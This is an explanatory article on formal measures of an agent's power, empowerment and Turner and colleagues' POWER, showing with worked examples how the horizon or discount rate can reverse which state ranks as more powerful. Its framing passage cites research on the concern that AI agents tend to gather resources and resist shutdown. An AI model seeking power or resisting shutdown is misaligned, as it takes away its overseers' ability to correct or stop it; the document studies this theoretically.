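# How the time horizon and the discount rate change which state counts as more powerful

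## How power is measured: states, goals, horizons and discounting

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as an animal, a robot or a chess program. One common definition of an agent's power is its ability to achieve goals in general. Money gives an agent power because it helps with many different goals. Physical restraint takes power away, and an agent that is switched off has none. Formal measures of power give each situation a number based on what an agent could do from it, so researchers can compare situations without first settling what the agent wants.

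Empowerment, one of the best-known measures of power, comes from information theory and reflects, roughly, how many different outcomes an agent can bring about in a set number of steps. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without imagining their whole lives with and without it. They value being prepared, and empowerment is an attempt to measure how prepared an agent is.

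POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, define it as a rescaled average of how well an agent could do at many possible goals. They wanted to examine the worry that AI agents with quite different goals would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal.

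Empowerment and POWER both require choosing how far ahead to look. Empowerment uses a number of steps, and POWER uses a discount rate, which sets how quickly rewards lose weight the later they arrive. Changing the number of steps or the discount rate can reverse which of two states counts as more powerful.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of an agent in a world is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to what happens. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

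MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes, illustrates this with an unreliable old machine. The object inside is dirty, clean, painted or ejected, and the agent has three buttons. "Wash" leaves the object clean with probability 0.9 and dirty otherwise. "Paint" works on a clean object with probability 0.8; otherwise the object is equally likely to stay clean or become dirty. "Eject" ends the game. The agent gets +10 for ejecting a painted object, nothing for ejecting an unpainted one, and −3 for each press of "wash" or "paint". A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, for instance "wash if dirty, paint if clean, eject if painted".

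Much of the theory of power deals with deterministic processes, in which each action has one certain result. Such a process can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each state and an arrow for each move. Suppose a hallway has one door to a garden and another to a cellar. The cellar leads only back to the hallway, while the garden door locks behind the agent, so the agent stays there. The graph has four arrows: hallway to garden, hallway to cellar, cellar to hallway, and garden to itself. The garden is a *stay state*, a state in which the agent can remain forever. Turner and colleagues call it a 1-cycle.

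They also attach a reward to each state, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. Suppose the rewards are 0.2 for the hallway, 0.9 for the cellar and 0.6 for the garden. An agent in the hallway can settle in the garden for 0.6 per step, or go back and forth between the hallway and the cellar for an average of 0.55. Going to the cellar gives more reward at first, but settling in the garden gives more in the long run, so the better policy depends on how much the agent discounts the future.

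### The discount rate

The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. A reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and 0.90 at γ = 0.99. In reinforcement learning, a γ near 1 therefore means the agent is patient, whereas in economics a high discount rate means impatience.

The value of a policy from a state is the sum of the discounted rewards it collects, starting with the reward of the present state. The optimal value, V*(s,γ), is the largest such sum that any policy can achieve from state s:

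V*(s,γ) = the maximum over policies of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, with s₀ = s

In the house with the garden, the agent in the hallway does best to settle in the garden when γ is above 0.75 and to shuttle to the cellar and back when γ is below 0.75. The optimal value of the hallway is 5.6 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.87 at γ = 0.5, and this difference reflects the change in policy as well as the change in discount weights.

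Discounting makes it possible to compare the total rewards of policies that run forever. Without it, a policy that earns 1 at every step and one that earns 2 both collect an infinite total, so the totals give no reason to prefer the second, according to MIT's notes. With γ below 1, both totals are finite and the second is larger.

Discounting can also be interpreted in terms of risk. Suppose the process has a probability 1−γ of ending after every step. The chance that it is still running after t steps is γ to the power t, so an agent that weights each reward by its chance of surviving to collect it discounts at exactly γ. At γ = 0.99, the process has a one per cent chance of ending at each step. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, take this account from Sozou (1998) and stress that it assumes the risk is constant and the agent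 knows exactly how large it is. An agent unsure of the risk would discount the future along a different curve.

Under the same reading, the process lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, since 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to that. This number is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.99 about 37 per cent of the total weight still lies beyond step 100.

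Other papers define the effective horizon differently. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses the number of steps after which half of the discount weight is left, which is 69 steps at γ = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the number of steps that contain all but a chosen small share ε of the weight. For ε = 0.01 and the same γ, that is 459 steps.

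| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Steps that hold half the weight | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

γ affects how stably a learning algorithm trains, and Fedus and colleagues note that recent work has treated it as a setting to tune. In practice, its value often reflects neither patience nor risk, so a γ from a training run may be weak evidence of how far into the future anyone cares about.

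### n-step empowerment

Empowerment treats an agent's actions as a message sent through a communication channel and the later state of the world as the output. The more reliably someone could infer the actions from that state, the more influence the agent has had.

The definition runs as follows. Fix a horizon of n steps. Treat each possible sequence of n actions as a single large action, which the agent chooses in advance and carries out without looking. Suppose that the agent picks among these sequences with some set of probabilities. The mutual information between the sequence A and the final state S is

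I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the final state, in bits, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the sequence is known. A fair choice among eight things carries 3 bits of uncertainty. The n-step empowerment of the starting state is the largest value of I(A;S) that any set of probabilities can produce. It describes what the agent could do, and the agent need not ever act in that way.

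In a deterministic world the formula collapses. Once the sequence is known there is no doubt about the final state, so H(S|A) is zero. What remains is H(S), which is largest when the agent spreads its choices evenly over all the states it can reach. This gives

n-step empowerment of s = log₂ |REACH(s,n)|

where REACH(s,n) is the *reach set*, the set of states that the agent can reach from s in exactly n steps, and the bars stand for its size. From the hallway the one-step reach set is garden and cellar, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. From the cellar the agent can reach only the hallway in one step, which gives log₂ 1, or 0 bits; in two steps it can reach the garden or be back in the cellar, which gives 1 bit. From the garden it is 0 bits at every horizon. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as the equivalent of death, because the agent then has no influence that it can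 perceive.

The word "exactly" matters in this definition. Exactly two steps after leaving the hallway, the agent can be in the garden or back in the hallway, but it cannot be in the cellar, although it could have been there after one step.

Noise lowers empowerment. In MIT's machine, an agent with a dirty object and one button press can try to wash it clean, paint it so that it stays dirty, or eject it. If every button worked perfectly, empowerment would be log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. But washing fails one time in ten, so an object that is dirty afterwards may have been either painted or unsuccessfully washed, and the channel's capacity drops to about 1.43 bits. That is as much influence as a free choice among about 2.7 states.

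Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive, because the later state in the definition is strictly what its sensors register. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. Empowerment is no higher beside the box than anywhere else if the agent cannot sense it, but when it can, empowerment is higher near the box because the same moves lead to results that the agent can tell apart. In the deterministic graphs that follow, the agent sees the state exactly, so counting reachable states is enough.

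### Average optimal value and POWER

Unlike empowerment, POWER is defined in terms of goals. It starts from a state's *average optimal value*, which is the mean of the state's optimal values under a great many reward functions. Because the agent learns its goal before it picks the best policy for that goal, a state scores well if it leaves good options open for many goals.

Turner and colleagues describe a case where this number would matter to an agent. The agent receives a new task from time to time, drawn at random from a known collection, and has as much free time as it needs between tasks. The best place to wait for the next task is the state with the highest average optimal value.

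A state's score depends on which reward functions are averaged. Turner and colleagues assume that every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1 in their numerical examples. This treats all states alike, so differences in score come only from the shape of the graph. They concede that they could prove little of interest without this assumption, because a distribution could be chosen to make any part of the graph look attractive. They also say that random goals are not a prediction of what engineers will build.

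If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the expected best of k draws is k/(k+1). The chance that all k draws fall below x is x to the power k, so the expected maximum is 1 − 1/(k+1). An agent with one option therefore expects ½, with two options ⅔, and with three options ¾. Each further option adds less than the one before, and the expected reward never reaches 1. Empowerment, by contrast, grows without limit, by one bit each time the number of reachable states doubles.

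Average optimal value has two awkward features, and POWER removes them:

POWER(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s,γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward of the present state because the agent is already there and can't change that. As γ approaches 1, the optimal value grows without bound because more and more steps count. The factor in front corrects for this by dividing by γ/(1−γ), the sum of the discounted weights on all steps after the present one, which turns a total into an average reward per step. POWER is therefore the average reward per step, weighted by γ, that an agent can expect from the next step onwards if it pursues each goal as well as it can.

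An agent in the garden has only one possible future, so its average optimal value is ½ · 1/(1−γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. Subtracting the present state's average reward of ½ and rescaling gives a POWER of ½ in both cases. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER takes this minimum value, the average reward of a single state, exactly when the agent has no choice about its future. POWER is highest in a state from which the agent can reach every state in one step and then stay there. With ten states in all, that maximum is 10/11.

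For any one discount rate, POWER and average optimal value rank states identically, because POWER subtracts the same expected reward of ½ from every state's average optimal value and multiplies the result by the same positive factor. The rescaling matters when the discount rate changes. In the garden, for example, average optimal value rises from 5 to 50 only because γ is larger.

### Three meanings of "farsighted"

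People call an agent farsighted for three different reasons, and arguments about power and time often slide between them.

A hard cut-off counts only the next n steps and gives no weight to anything afterwards. In an example from MIT's notes, the agent can collect a reward of 5 in one step or 100 in two. With two or more steps left it should head for the 100, and with one step left it should take the 5. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* treats this kind of cut-off as a special discount function whose weight drops to zero after a fixed step. Empowerment's n-step horizon is stricter because its formula includes only the state at the end of the sequence, so it ignores the states on the way there as well as everything after step n.

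"Horizon" can also refer to how much an agent discounts the future, which is set by the discount rate γ. When γ is between 0 and 1, the agent gives every future step some weight, however small, with no cutoff. Turner and colleagues use "horizon" in this sense and call an agent farsighted when γ is close to 1.

The remaining sense is how far an agent can see or plan, which is separate from γ. A chess program that searches five moves ahead is limited in this way even if its designers set γ to 0.999, and an agent with a perfect map of its world may have a γ of 0.1 and act only for the next reward or two. The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern agents that act optimally, so they assume no limit on planning and only γ varies.

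In empowerment, the horizon n often sets both which outcomes count and how much of the world the agent must know to compute its score. Salge and colleagues describe the horizon as a local "cone of view", outside which the world could be different without changing the score. Computing time tends to determine the size of n. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten, so a researcher may choose a small n because a larger one is too slow to compute, rather than because only the next few steps matter.

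### The waiting state and the two-option state

Turner and colleagues compare two states on a small graph and ask which has more power. Both lead to stay states, where the agent remains for good. The *waiting state* has a single arrow, to a middle state in which the agent cannot remain, and the middle state has arrows to three different stay states. The *two-option state* has arrows to two different stay states. An agent in the waiting state can eventually choose among three stay states but must first take a step on which it has no choice, while an agent in the two-option state chooses between two immediately.

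Which of these states scores higher depends on the horizon n for empowerment and on the discount rate γ for POWER. A *ranking reversal* occurs when, in the same world, one state scores higher than another at one horizon or discount rate and lower at a different one. A score that uses a discount rate changes smoothly with γ, so the two states tie at the value where their order changes, called the *crossing point*. A horizon changes in whole steps, so the order can flip from one n to the next without a tie.

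## Reversals in n-step empowerment

Empowerment ranks the waiting state below the two-option state at a horizon of one step and above it at every longer horizon. In one step, an agent in the waiting state can reach only the middle state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. An agent in the two-option state can reach either of two stay states, so its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. In two steps, an agent that starts in the waiting state can reach any of three stay states, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, while the two-option state's remains 1 bit. Neither value changes at longer horizons, because an agent that reaches a stay state remains there.

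The reversal also occurs if we count every state the agent could have occupied by step n, including its starting state, instead of only the states it can reach in exactly n steps. The count for the waiting state is then two at n = 1 and five at n = 2, while that for the two-option state is three at both, so the order changes at n = 2.

The order reverses at a larger n if the agent has to wait longer. If ten forced steps, rather than one, separate the waiting state from its three options, the order reverses at n = 11. At n = 5, the waiting state scores 0 bits because the options are more than five steps away, even though the agent only has to walk down a corridor to have more choice than in the other state.

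### A reversal in a noisy world

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives a small example with three states and two actions whose results are partly random. The paper converts empowerment into an effective number of outcomes, where 1 means no influence and 2 means as much influence as a free choice between two distinct results.

| State | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
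|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| State 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

State 2 has the highest score at one step because its two actions never have the same result. In state 1 the results overlap because one action leaves the agent where it is nine times in ten and otherwise moves it to state 2. With two steps, an agent in state 1 can end up in any of the three states, which raises its score above 2 and makes it the highest.

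The lead then shrinks, whereas the waiting state keeps its lead forever. An agent that tries to remain in state 1 succeeds with probability 0.81 over two steps and 0.59 over five, so it loses the ability to choose that outcome. By n = 5 the two states have almost equal empowerment. A noisy world can therefore have a reversal that matters at only a few horizons.

Jung and colleagues instead use the table to show why empowerment is calculated with the best mix of action sequences rather than an even one. An even mix gives state 2 only 1.14 effective outcomes at n = 5, because most of the longer sequences end in state 3, which the agent cannot leave. The order of states 1 and 2 still changes at n = 2 under the even mix.

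### The maze maps

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, maps the empowerment of every square in a ten-by-ten maze at horizons of n = 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring square or stays put, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The agent always knows its position, so its empowerment depends only on how many squares it can reach in n steps. The table gives the range of empowerment on each map, the corresponding numbers of reachable squares, and the number an agent could reach on an endless grid without walls, which is 2n² + 2n + 1.

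| Horizon n | Lowest score in the maze | Highest score in the maze | Endless open grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 bits (2 squares) | 2.32 bits (5 squares) | 5 squares |
| 2 | 1.58 bits (3 squares) | 3.70 bits (13 squares) | 13 squares |
| 5 | 3.46 bits (11 squares) | 5.52 bits (46 squares) | 61 squares |
| 10 | 4.50 bits (about 23 squares) | 6.41 bits (85 squares) | 221 squares |

The one-step map shows only how many walls touch each square. Five actions can have at most five different results, so the only possible scores are the five values from log₂ 1 to log₂ 5. No square in this maze has walls on all four sides, so none scores 0 bits. With four scores left for a hundred squares, at least 25 squares must share a score. Many of the changes between the one-step map and the later ones therefore come from a longer horizon breaking ties, which is a weaker effect than a reversal.

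At two steps, the best squares in the maze score as well as any square on an endless plain. They score lower at five steps and much lower at ten, as the walls and the outer boundary restrict where the agent can go. From five steps onwards, the highest-scoring squares are central ones, from which the agent can reach many places quickly.

Salge and colleagues point out that an agent locked in a small room can have the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. Suppose the room is three squares by three and the agent stands in the middle. It can stay or move in four directions, as it could in the field, so both positions score 2.32 bits. By n = 2 the agent in the room can reach all nine squares, so its score does not rise at longer horizons.

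The locked room and an endless corridor show a true reversal. In a straight corridor one square wide, the agent can reach 2n + 1 squares in n steps.

| Squares reachable in n steps | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a locked 3 × 3 room | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Endless corridor | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 21 |
| Open field | 5 | 13 | 25 | 41 | 61 | 221 |

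The prisoner has higher n-step empowerment than the person in the corridor up to n = 3, the same at n = 4, and lower from n = 5. Most people would say that the prisoner has less power, and the ranking matches that judgment only from n = 5. But the short-horizon scores are correct about the next three steps, in which the prisoner can reach more places.

### Can a short horizon reveal the whole world?

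Klyubin and colleagues found that squares in their maze with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the other squares. This is some evidence that scores over a few steps reliably reflect the layout of the whole world, which would make the choice of horizon matter less. However, ten steps is a long horizon for such a small maze, since an agent can reach between about 23 and 85 of its 100 squares in that many steps.

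Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv ran a larger test in *On Preferred States of Agents*, comparing empowerment with closeness centrality, a measure from network analysis that is high for a point with short routes to all other points. Unlike empowerment, closeness centrality requires a map of the whole network.

Their first world was the grid with the pushable box, which the agent could see. Starting with the agent on top of the box, they followed every possible sequence of 30 actions, which gave a network of 419,121 states. They then compared centrality with empowerment at three, five and seven steps and found a very strong correlation wherever the agent could reach the box within the horizon. Beyond that distance, empowerment was the same everywhere. In the original five-step version, by Klyubin and colleagues, empowerment is 5.93 bits on every square more than five steps from the box and 7.79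 bits on the box itself. An agent six squares from the box therefore has the same empowerment as one sixty squares away at n = 5, but more at n = 7.

The taxi example of Jung and colleagues shows the same limit. A taxi picks up and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid, and the researchers score each state at n = 3. A waiting passenger raises the empowerment of the passenger's square and of squares up to two steps away. From further away, the taxi cannot reach the passenger and pick them up within three actions.

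Anthony and colleagues' other world was a network of 400,000 points in which a few points have very many links and most have few. They scored it at horizons from two to seven steps. Empowerment again correlated with centrality, but with too many steps the agent could get almost anywhere, so nearly all points scored the same. The number of steps at which this happens depends on the world's size and how closely it is connected. Ten steps do not cover a maze of 100 squares, but a handful can be enough for a far larger network with well-connected hubs.

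These results support using short horizons in worlds with much the same structure throughout. Salge and colleagues note that nobody has worked out in general when empowerment tracks such global features. The waiting state with ten forced steps is a simple case where it doesn't.

### When the horizon is too long

A very long horizon creates a different problem, because every state can end up with the same score. Salge and colleagues consider the maze at n = 100. An agent can reach any square from any other in at most 99 moves and can stand still for the remaining steps, so it can be on any of the 100 squares at step 100. Every square therefore scores log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

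At 100 steps every square has the same empowerment, so an agent that moves to the neighbouring square with the highest score would have no reason to go in any particular direction. The central squares scored higher at ten steps and are still closer to everything, but the 100-step score counts only where the agent can be at the end. A discounted version of empowerment would also give credit for getting there sooner.

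Salge and colleagues describe another way the empowerment map can become flat. If the agent could perceive every action it had ever taken, each sequence of actions would lead to a different perceived result. With five actions to choose from at each step, every square would score n × log₂ 5 bits, which is 11.6 bits at n = 5, regardless of the walls. They call the general problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent that can know and do everything finds no place better than another, so the gods have to act through figures with limited powers.

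Long horizons do not equalize scores in every world, however. The waiting state and the two-option state stay at 1.585 bits and 1 bit however large n becomes, because an agent that has entered one stay state cannot go back and choose another. In a deterministic world where the agent can always stand still, its long-run score is the logarithm of the number of states it can ever reach. A very long horizon therefore removes differences the agent can make up with time, such as a poor starting position in a maze, but keeps permanent ones, such as being on the wrong side of a locked door.

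### Odd and even horizons

If the agent cannot stand still, a state's n-step empowerment may not converge as n grows. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a state's empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even.

In one example, a hall leads to a kitchen and a study, each of which leads only back to the hall, and the agent has to change rooms at every step. If it starts in the hall, it is in the kitchen or the study after any odd number of steps and back in the hall after any even number. The hall therefore scores 1 bit at odd horizons and 0 bits at even ones, while the kitchen scores 0 bits at odd horizons and 1 bit at even ones. Which of the two rooms counts as more powerful changes each time the horizon grows by one step, no matter how long the horizon already is.

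Letting the agent stand still ends the alternation. From n = 2 onwards, it can be in any of the three rooms wherever it started, so every room scores 1.585 bits. Counting the rooms it can reach within n steps, instead of in exactly n, has the same effect. The score now has a long-run limit, but the limit is again the same for every room.

Turner and colleagues present POWER as the better measure in such cases because it always converges as the discount rate approaches 1. With uniformly random rewards, the POWER of all three rooms approaches 7/12, the average of the hall's expected reward (½) and the expected reward of the better of the other two rooms (⅔). This shared limit does not rank the rooms either. For any discount rate below 1, the hall scores slightly higher than the kitchen because an agent in the hall can go straight to the better room.

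Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment requires "an arbitrary choice of horizon" and ignores the agent's discount rate. The examples above support the first part, since the horizon can decide which state ranks higher, and as it grows without bound, empowerment may not rank the states or may not converge. But the choice is not always arbitrary. If an agent has to finish in exactly 20 steps, 20 is the natural horizon. POWER also requires choosing a discount rate, and that choice is easy to justify only if the agent really has one.

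Turner and colleagues also describe a problem that no choice of n can fix. Suppose an agent picks one of two corridors and then enters one of two rooms, where it stays. In one building, the left corridor leads only to the left room and the right corridor only to the right room. In the other, each corridor leads to both rooms. Empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon in both buildings, because the agent always has two possible positions. But if there is one reward in the left corridor and another in the right room, the agent can collect both only in the second building. They suggest that empowerment might handle this case if it measured the agent's influence over its whole path instead of its final state.

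### How researchers choose the horizon

Computing time limits the horizon most in noisy worlds, where the standard method compares every sequence of actions with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of sequences. With five actions, going from three steps to five multiplies the work by 625, and going from three to ten multiplies it by about six billion. A small deterministic world takes much less work because a program can merge sequences as soon as they reach the same state, so the 100-step map of the maze takes little time to compute.

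Researchers have found ways to estimate empowerment over longer horizons with less computation. One method keeps only the few action sequences that add most to empowerment and extends them from the states where they end. In deterministic worlds, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, sample action sequences at random and count the different states they reach.

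Sampling can make states with equal empowerment look different. Suppose two states each lead to ten outcomes, so both have an empowerment of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. From the first state, random action sequences are equally likely to reach each outcome. From the second, 91 per cent of them reach the same outcome and 1 per cent reach each of the other nine. By Salge, Glackin and Polani's formula, 50 samples find about 9.95 outcomes from the first state and about 4.6 from the second, so the estimates are roughly 3.3 and 2.2 bits. A researcher could mistake this gap for a difference in power, but it only reflects how easily random actions find the outcomes.

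For each of three simulated control tasks, Jung and colleagues "informally determined" the shortest horizon n that produced the behaviour they wanted. Three steps were enough to swing up and balance a pendulum and to keep a bicycle upright. The acrobot, a two-part robot that swings like a gymnast on a bar, needed five steps to reach a handstand and hold it. For the bicycle and the acrobot, they kept each action going for four simulation steps, so the bicycle's three-step horizon covered twelve simulation steps and the acrobot's five-step horizon covered twenty. "3-step empowerment" may therefore cover very different amounts of time in different studies.

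The horizon also interacts with the amount of noise added to the simulation. If the noise is small compared with the distances between possible outcomes, almost every action sequence looks distinct and every state scores close to the maximum. If it is large, the outcomes blur together and the agent seems to have little influence. A longer horizon usually spreads the outcomes further apart, so a noise level that works at three steps may be wrong at ten. Jung and colleagues say they know of no systematic way to set these values and rely on trial and error.

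The empowerment-driven agent swung up and balanced the pendulum almost as well as a method with an explicit goal, although it had not been given one. But the researchers knew what success looked like when they chose the horizon, so their choice of n gave the agent some information about the task. The acrobot also had a ready-made balancing action, which was useful only close to the handstand. The experiments show that a suitable horizon exists for each task, but not how to find it without already knowing which states the agent should prefer.

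## Reversals in average optimal value as the discount rate changes

Changing the discount rate can reverse which of two states has more POWER, just as changing the horizon can. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the two-option state has more POWER than the waiting state when the discount rate γ is below ⅔ and less when γ is above ⅔. Turner and colleagues give formulas for the average optimal value of both states.

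An agent in the two-option state collects the reward of its present state, which is ½ on average. It then moves to the better of the two stay states and remains there. The better of two rewards is ⅔ on average, and the discount weights on all the steps after the present one add up to γ/(1−γ), so

average optimal value of the two-option state = ½ + ⅔ · γ/(1−γ)

An agent in the waiting state also starts with ½. Its next step takes it to the middle state, which adds another ½, weighted by γ. From then on it stays in the best of three stay states, which gives ¾ on average. The weights on those steps add up to γ²/(1−γ), so

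average optimal value of the waiting state = ½ + ½γ + ¾ · γ²/(1−γ)

Subtracting the present reward of ½ and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ gives POWER:

POWER of the two-option state = ⅔

POWER of the waiting state = ½(1−γ) + ¾γ = ½ + γ/4

The two scores are equal when γ/4 = ⅔ − ½, which gives a crossing point of γ = ⅔.

| γ | Average optimal value, waiting state | Average optimal value, two-option state | POWER, waiting state | POWER, two-option state |
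|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.558 | 0.574 | 0.525 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.167 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| ⅔ | 1.833 | 1.833 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 7.025 | 6.500 | 0.725 | 0.667 |
| 0.99 | 74.50 | 66.50 | 0.748 | 0.667 |

The agent in the waiting state gets ½ on the next step where the other agent gets ⅔, a loss of 1/6. On every later step it gets ¾ instead of ⅔, a gain of 1/12. Without discounting, two later steps would make up the loss, and the agent would be ahead after that. With discounting, the later steps together must weigh twice as much as the waiting step to make up the loss. They do at γ = ⅔, where the effective horizon is three steps, one to wait and two to make up the loss.

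POWER is an average over goals, so a state with more POWER can still be a worse place to start for some goals. Suppose the five stay states are all different and γ is close to 1. Each stay state is equally likely to have the highest of the five independent rewards, so the waiting state is better for about 60 per cent of goals and the two-option state for the other 40 per cent.

The crossing point also depends on how rewards are distributed. In some other examples, Turner and colleagues use a distribution that favours high rewards, in which the chance of a reward below x is x². One reward then averages ⅔, the best of two averages 4/5 and the best of three averages 6/7, which moves the crossing point to 0.7. If the chance is √x instead, low rewards are more common and the crossing point is 0.625.

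In general, the crossing point is the benefit of a second option divided by the combined benefit of a second and a third. For any continuous distribution, the third option adds some benefit, but less than the second, so the crossing point lies between ½ and 1. The reversal therefore occurs for every continuous distribution, though its location depends on which one is chosen.

### Longer delays

Turner and colleagues prove a general rule for the cost of waiting. Suppose an agent in state s₀ has to take ℓ forced steps to reach a state s_ℓ, where it may have a choice. Then

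POWER(s₀,γ) = (1−γ^ℓ) · ½ + γ^ℓ · POWER(s_ℓ,γ)

The rule follows from reading POWER as a weighted average of the rewards from the next step onwards, with a weight of (1−γ)γ^(t−1) on step t. The forced steps have a total weight of 1−γ^ℓ and an average reward of ½ each. The remaining weight, γ^ℓ, applies to the POWER of s_ℓ. For the waiting state, ℓ is 1 and s_ℓ is the middle state, whose POWER is ¾, so the rule gives ½ + γ/4 as before.

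The same rule gives the crossing point for any number of options. Let one state lead to k stay states after ℓ forced steps, and let another offer m stay states at once. With uniform rewards, the best of k averages k/(k+1). The two states have equal POWER when

½ + γ^ℓ · (k/(k+1) − ½) = m/(m+1)

and solving for γ gives

γ = [ (m/(m+1) − ½) / (k/(k+1) − ½) ]^(1/ℓ)

For three options against two, the bracket is (1/6)/(1/4), or ⅔, so the crossing point is γ = 0.667 after one forced step, 0.816 after two, 0.922 after five and 0.960 after ten. The last of these corresponds to an effective horizon of about 25 steps. Empowerment ranks the state with ten forced steps higher as soon as the horizon reaches 11, because it ignores what happens on the way. POWER includes the ten steps of ordinary rewards, which the extra option has to make up for.

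We can also fix γ and find how long a delay the third option can make up for. At γ = 0.99, three delayed options beat two immediate ones as long as 0.99^ℓ is above ⅔, which holds for delays of up to 40 steps (0.99^40 ≈ 0.669 and 0.99^41 ≈ 0.662). The delayed state scores 0.6672 after 40 forced steps and 0.6656 after 41, compared with 0.6667 for the two-option state.

Adding more options can make a longer delay worthwhile, but only up to a point.

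| Forced steps at γ = 0.99 | Fewest delayed options that beat two immediate ones |
|---|---|
| 40 | 3 |
| 41 | 4 |
| 70 | 6 |
| 90 | 11 |
| 100 | 22 |
| 109 | 640 |
| 110 | no number is enough |

The limit exists because no reward is higher than 1. Even with infinitely many options, the best reward at the end of the corridor would average 1, so the POWER of the state at the start would be ½ + ½γ^ℓ. This is higher than the two-option state's ⅔ only if γ^ℓ is above ⅓. At γ = 0.99, γ^ℓ is 0.334 for a corridor of 109 steps and 0.331 for one of 110, so if the corridor has 110 or more steps, the two-option state has more POWER regardless of how many options are at the end.

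Empowerment has no such limit. A million stay states at the end of a 110-step corridor give about 20 bits at every horizon of 111 steps or more, while the two-option state gives 1 bit. POWER also ranks the million options higher if γ is large enough. At γ = 0.999, three options beat two after delays of up to 405 steps, and a large enough number of options beats two after delays of up to 1,098 steps. When γ is close to 1, these limits are about 0.4 and 1.1 times the effective horizon.

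All these figures assume that an agent gets an average reward on each forced step. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the delay rule to forced steps with their own expected rewards. The printed formula omits a factor of 1−γ on those rewards, which its simplified form for identical rewards requires. With that factor restored, the waiting state's POWER is (1−γ)c + ¾γ if the middle state gives an average reward of c. If the middle state always gives zero reward, the crossing point rises from 0.667 to 0.889. If its average reward is ⅔ or more, the waiting state has more POWER at every discount rate between 0 and 1, so no reversal occurs.

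### Short and long views of a maze

In 2022, Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, studied POWER in a maze of 31 cells. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. For each of many random goals, a program finds the best policy and records how much reward the agent can get starting from each cell.

At γ = 0.01, the maze's junctions have the most POWER, wherever they are, followed by corridor cells and then dead ends. Almost all the weight is on the next step at this discount rate, so a cell's POWER is close to the expected best reward among the cells the agent could be in one step later. There are two such cells for a dead end, three for a corridor cell and four for a three-way junction, which gives POWER values of about 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80.

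At γ = 0.99, POWER is highest in a few cells near the centre. Two of the junctions give the agent the same number of moves, but one is at least ten steps from the far corner of the maze, while the other is at most seven steps from any cell. They have almost equal POWER at γ = 0.01, but the central one has more at γ = 0.99.

Here the higher discount rate only breaks a tie. A reversal requires a cell with fewer moves to be in a better position. One example is a corridor of seven cells in a row, with an eighth cell opening off the second. The second cell is a junction with four possible next positions, including staying put. The fourth cell, in the middle of the corridor, has three. When γ is close to 0, the junction scores about 0.80 and the middle cell about 0.75.

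When γ is close to 1, an agent with almost any goal will walk to the best cell and stay there. Its starting point matters only because of the steps it spends walking. The other seven cells are on average 2.43 steps from the junction and 2.14 steps from the middle cell, so the middle cell has more POWER. The same argument applies to any maze in which the agent can stand still and there is only one route between each pair of cells. In such a maze, when γ is close enough to 1, cells with a shorter average distance to the others have more POWER. This ranking is the same as ranking by closeness centrality, which Anthony and colleagues compared with empowerment.

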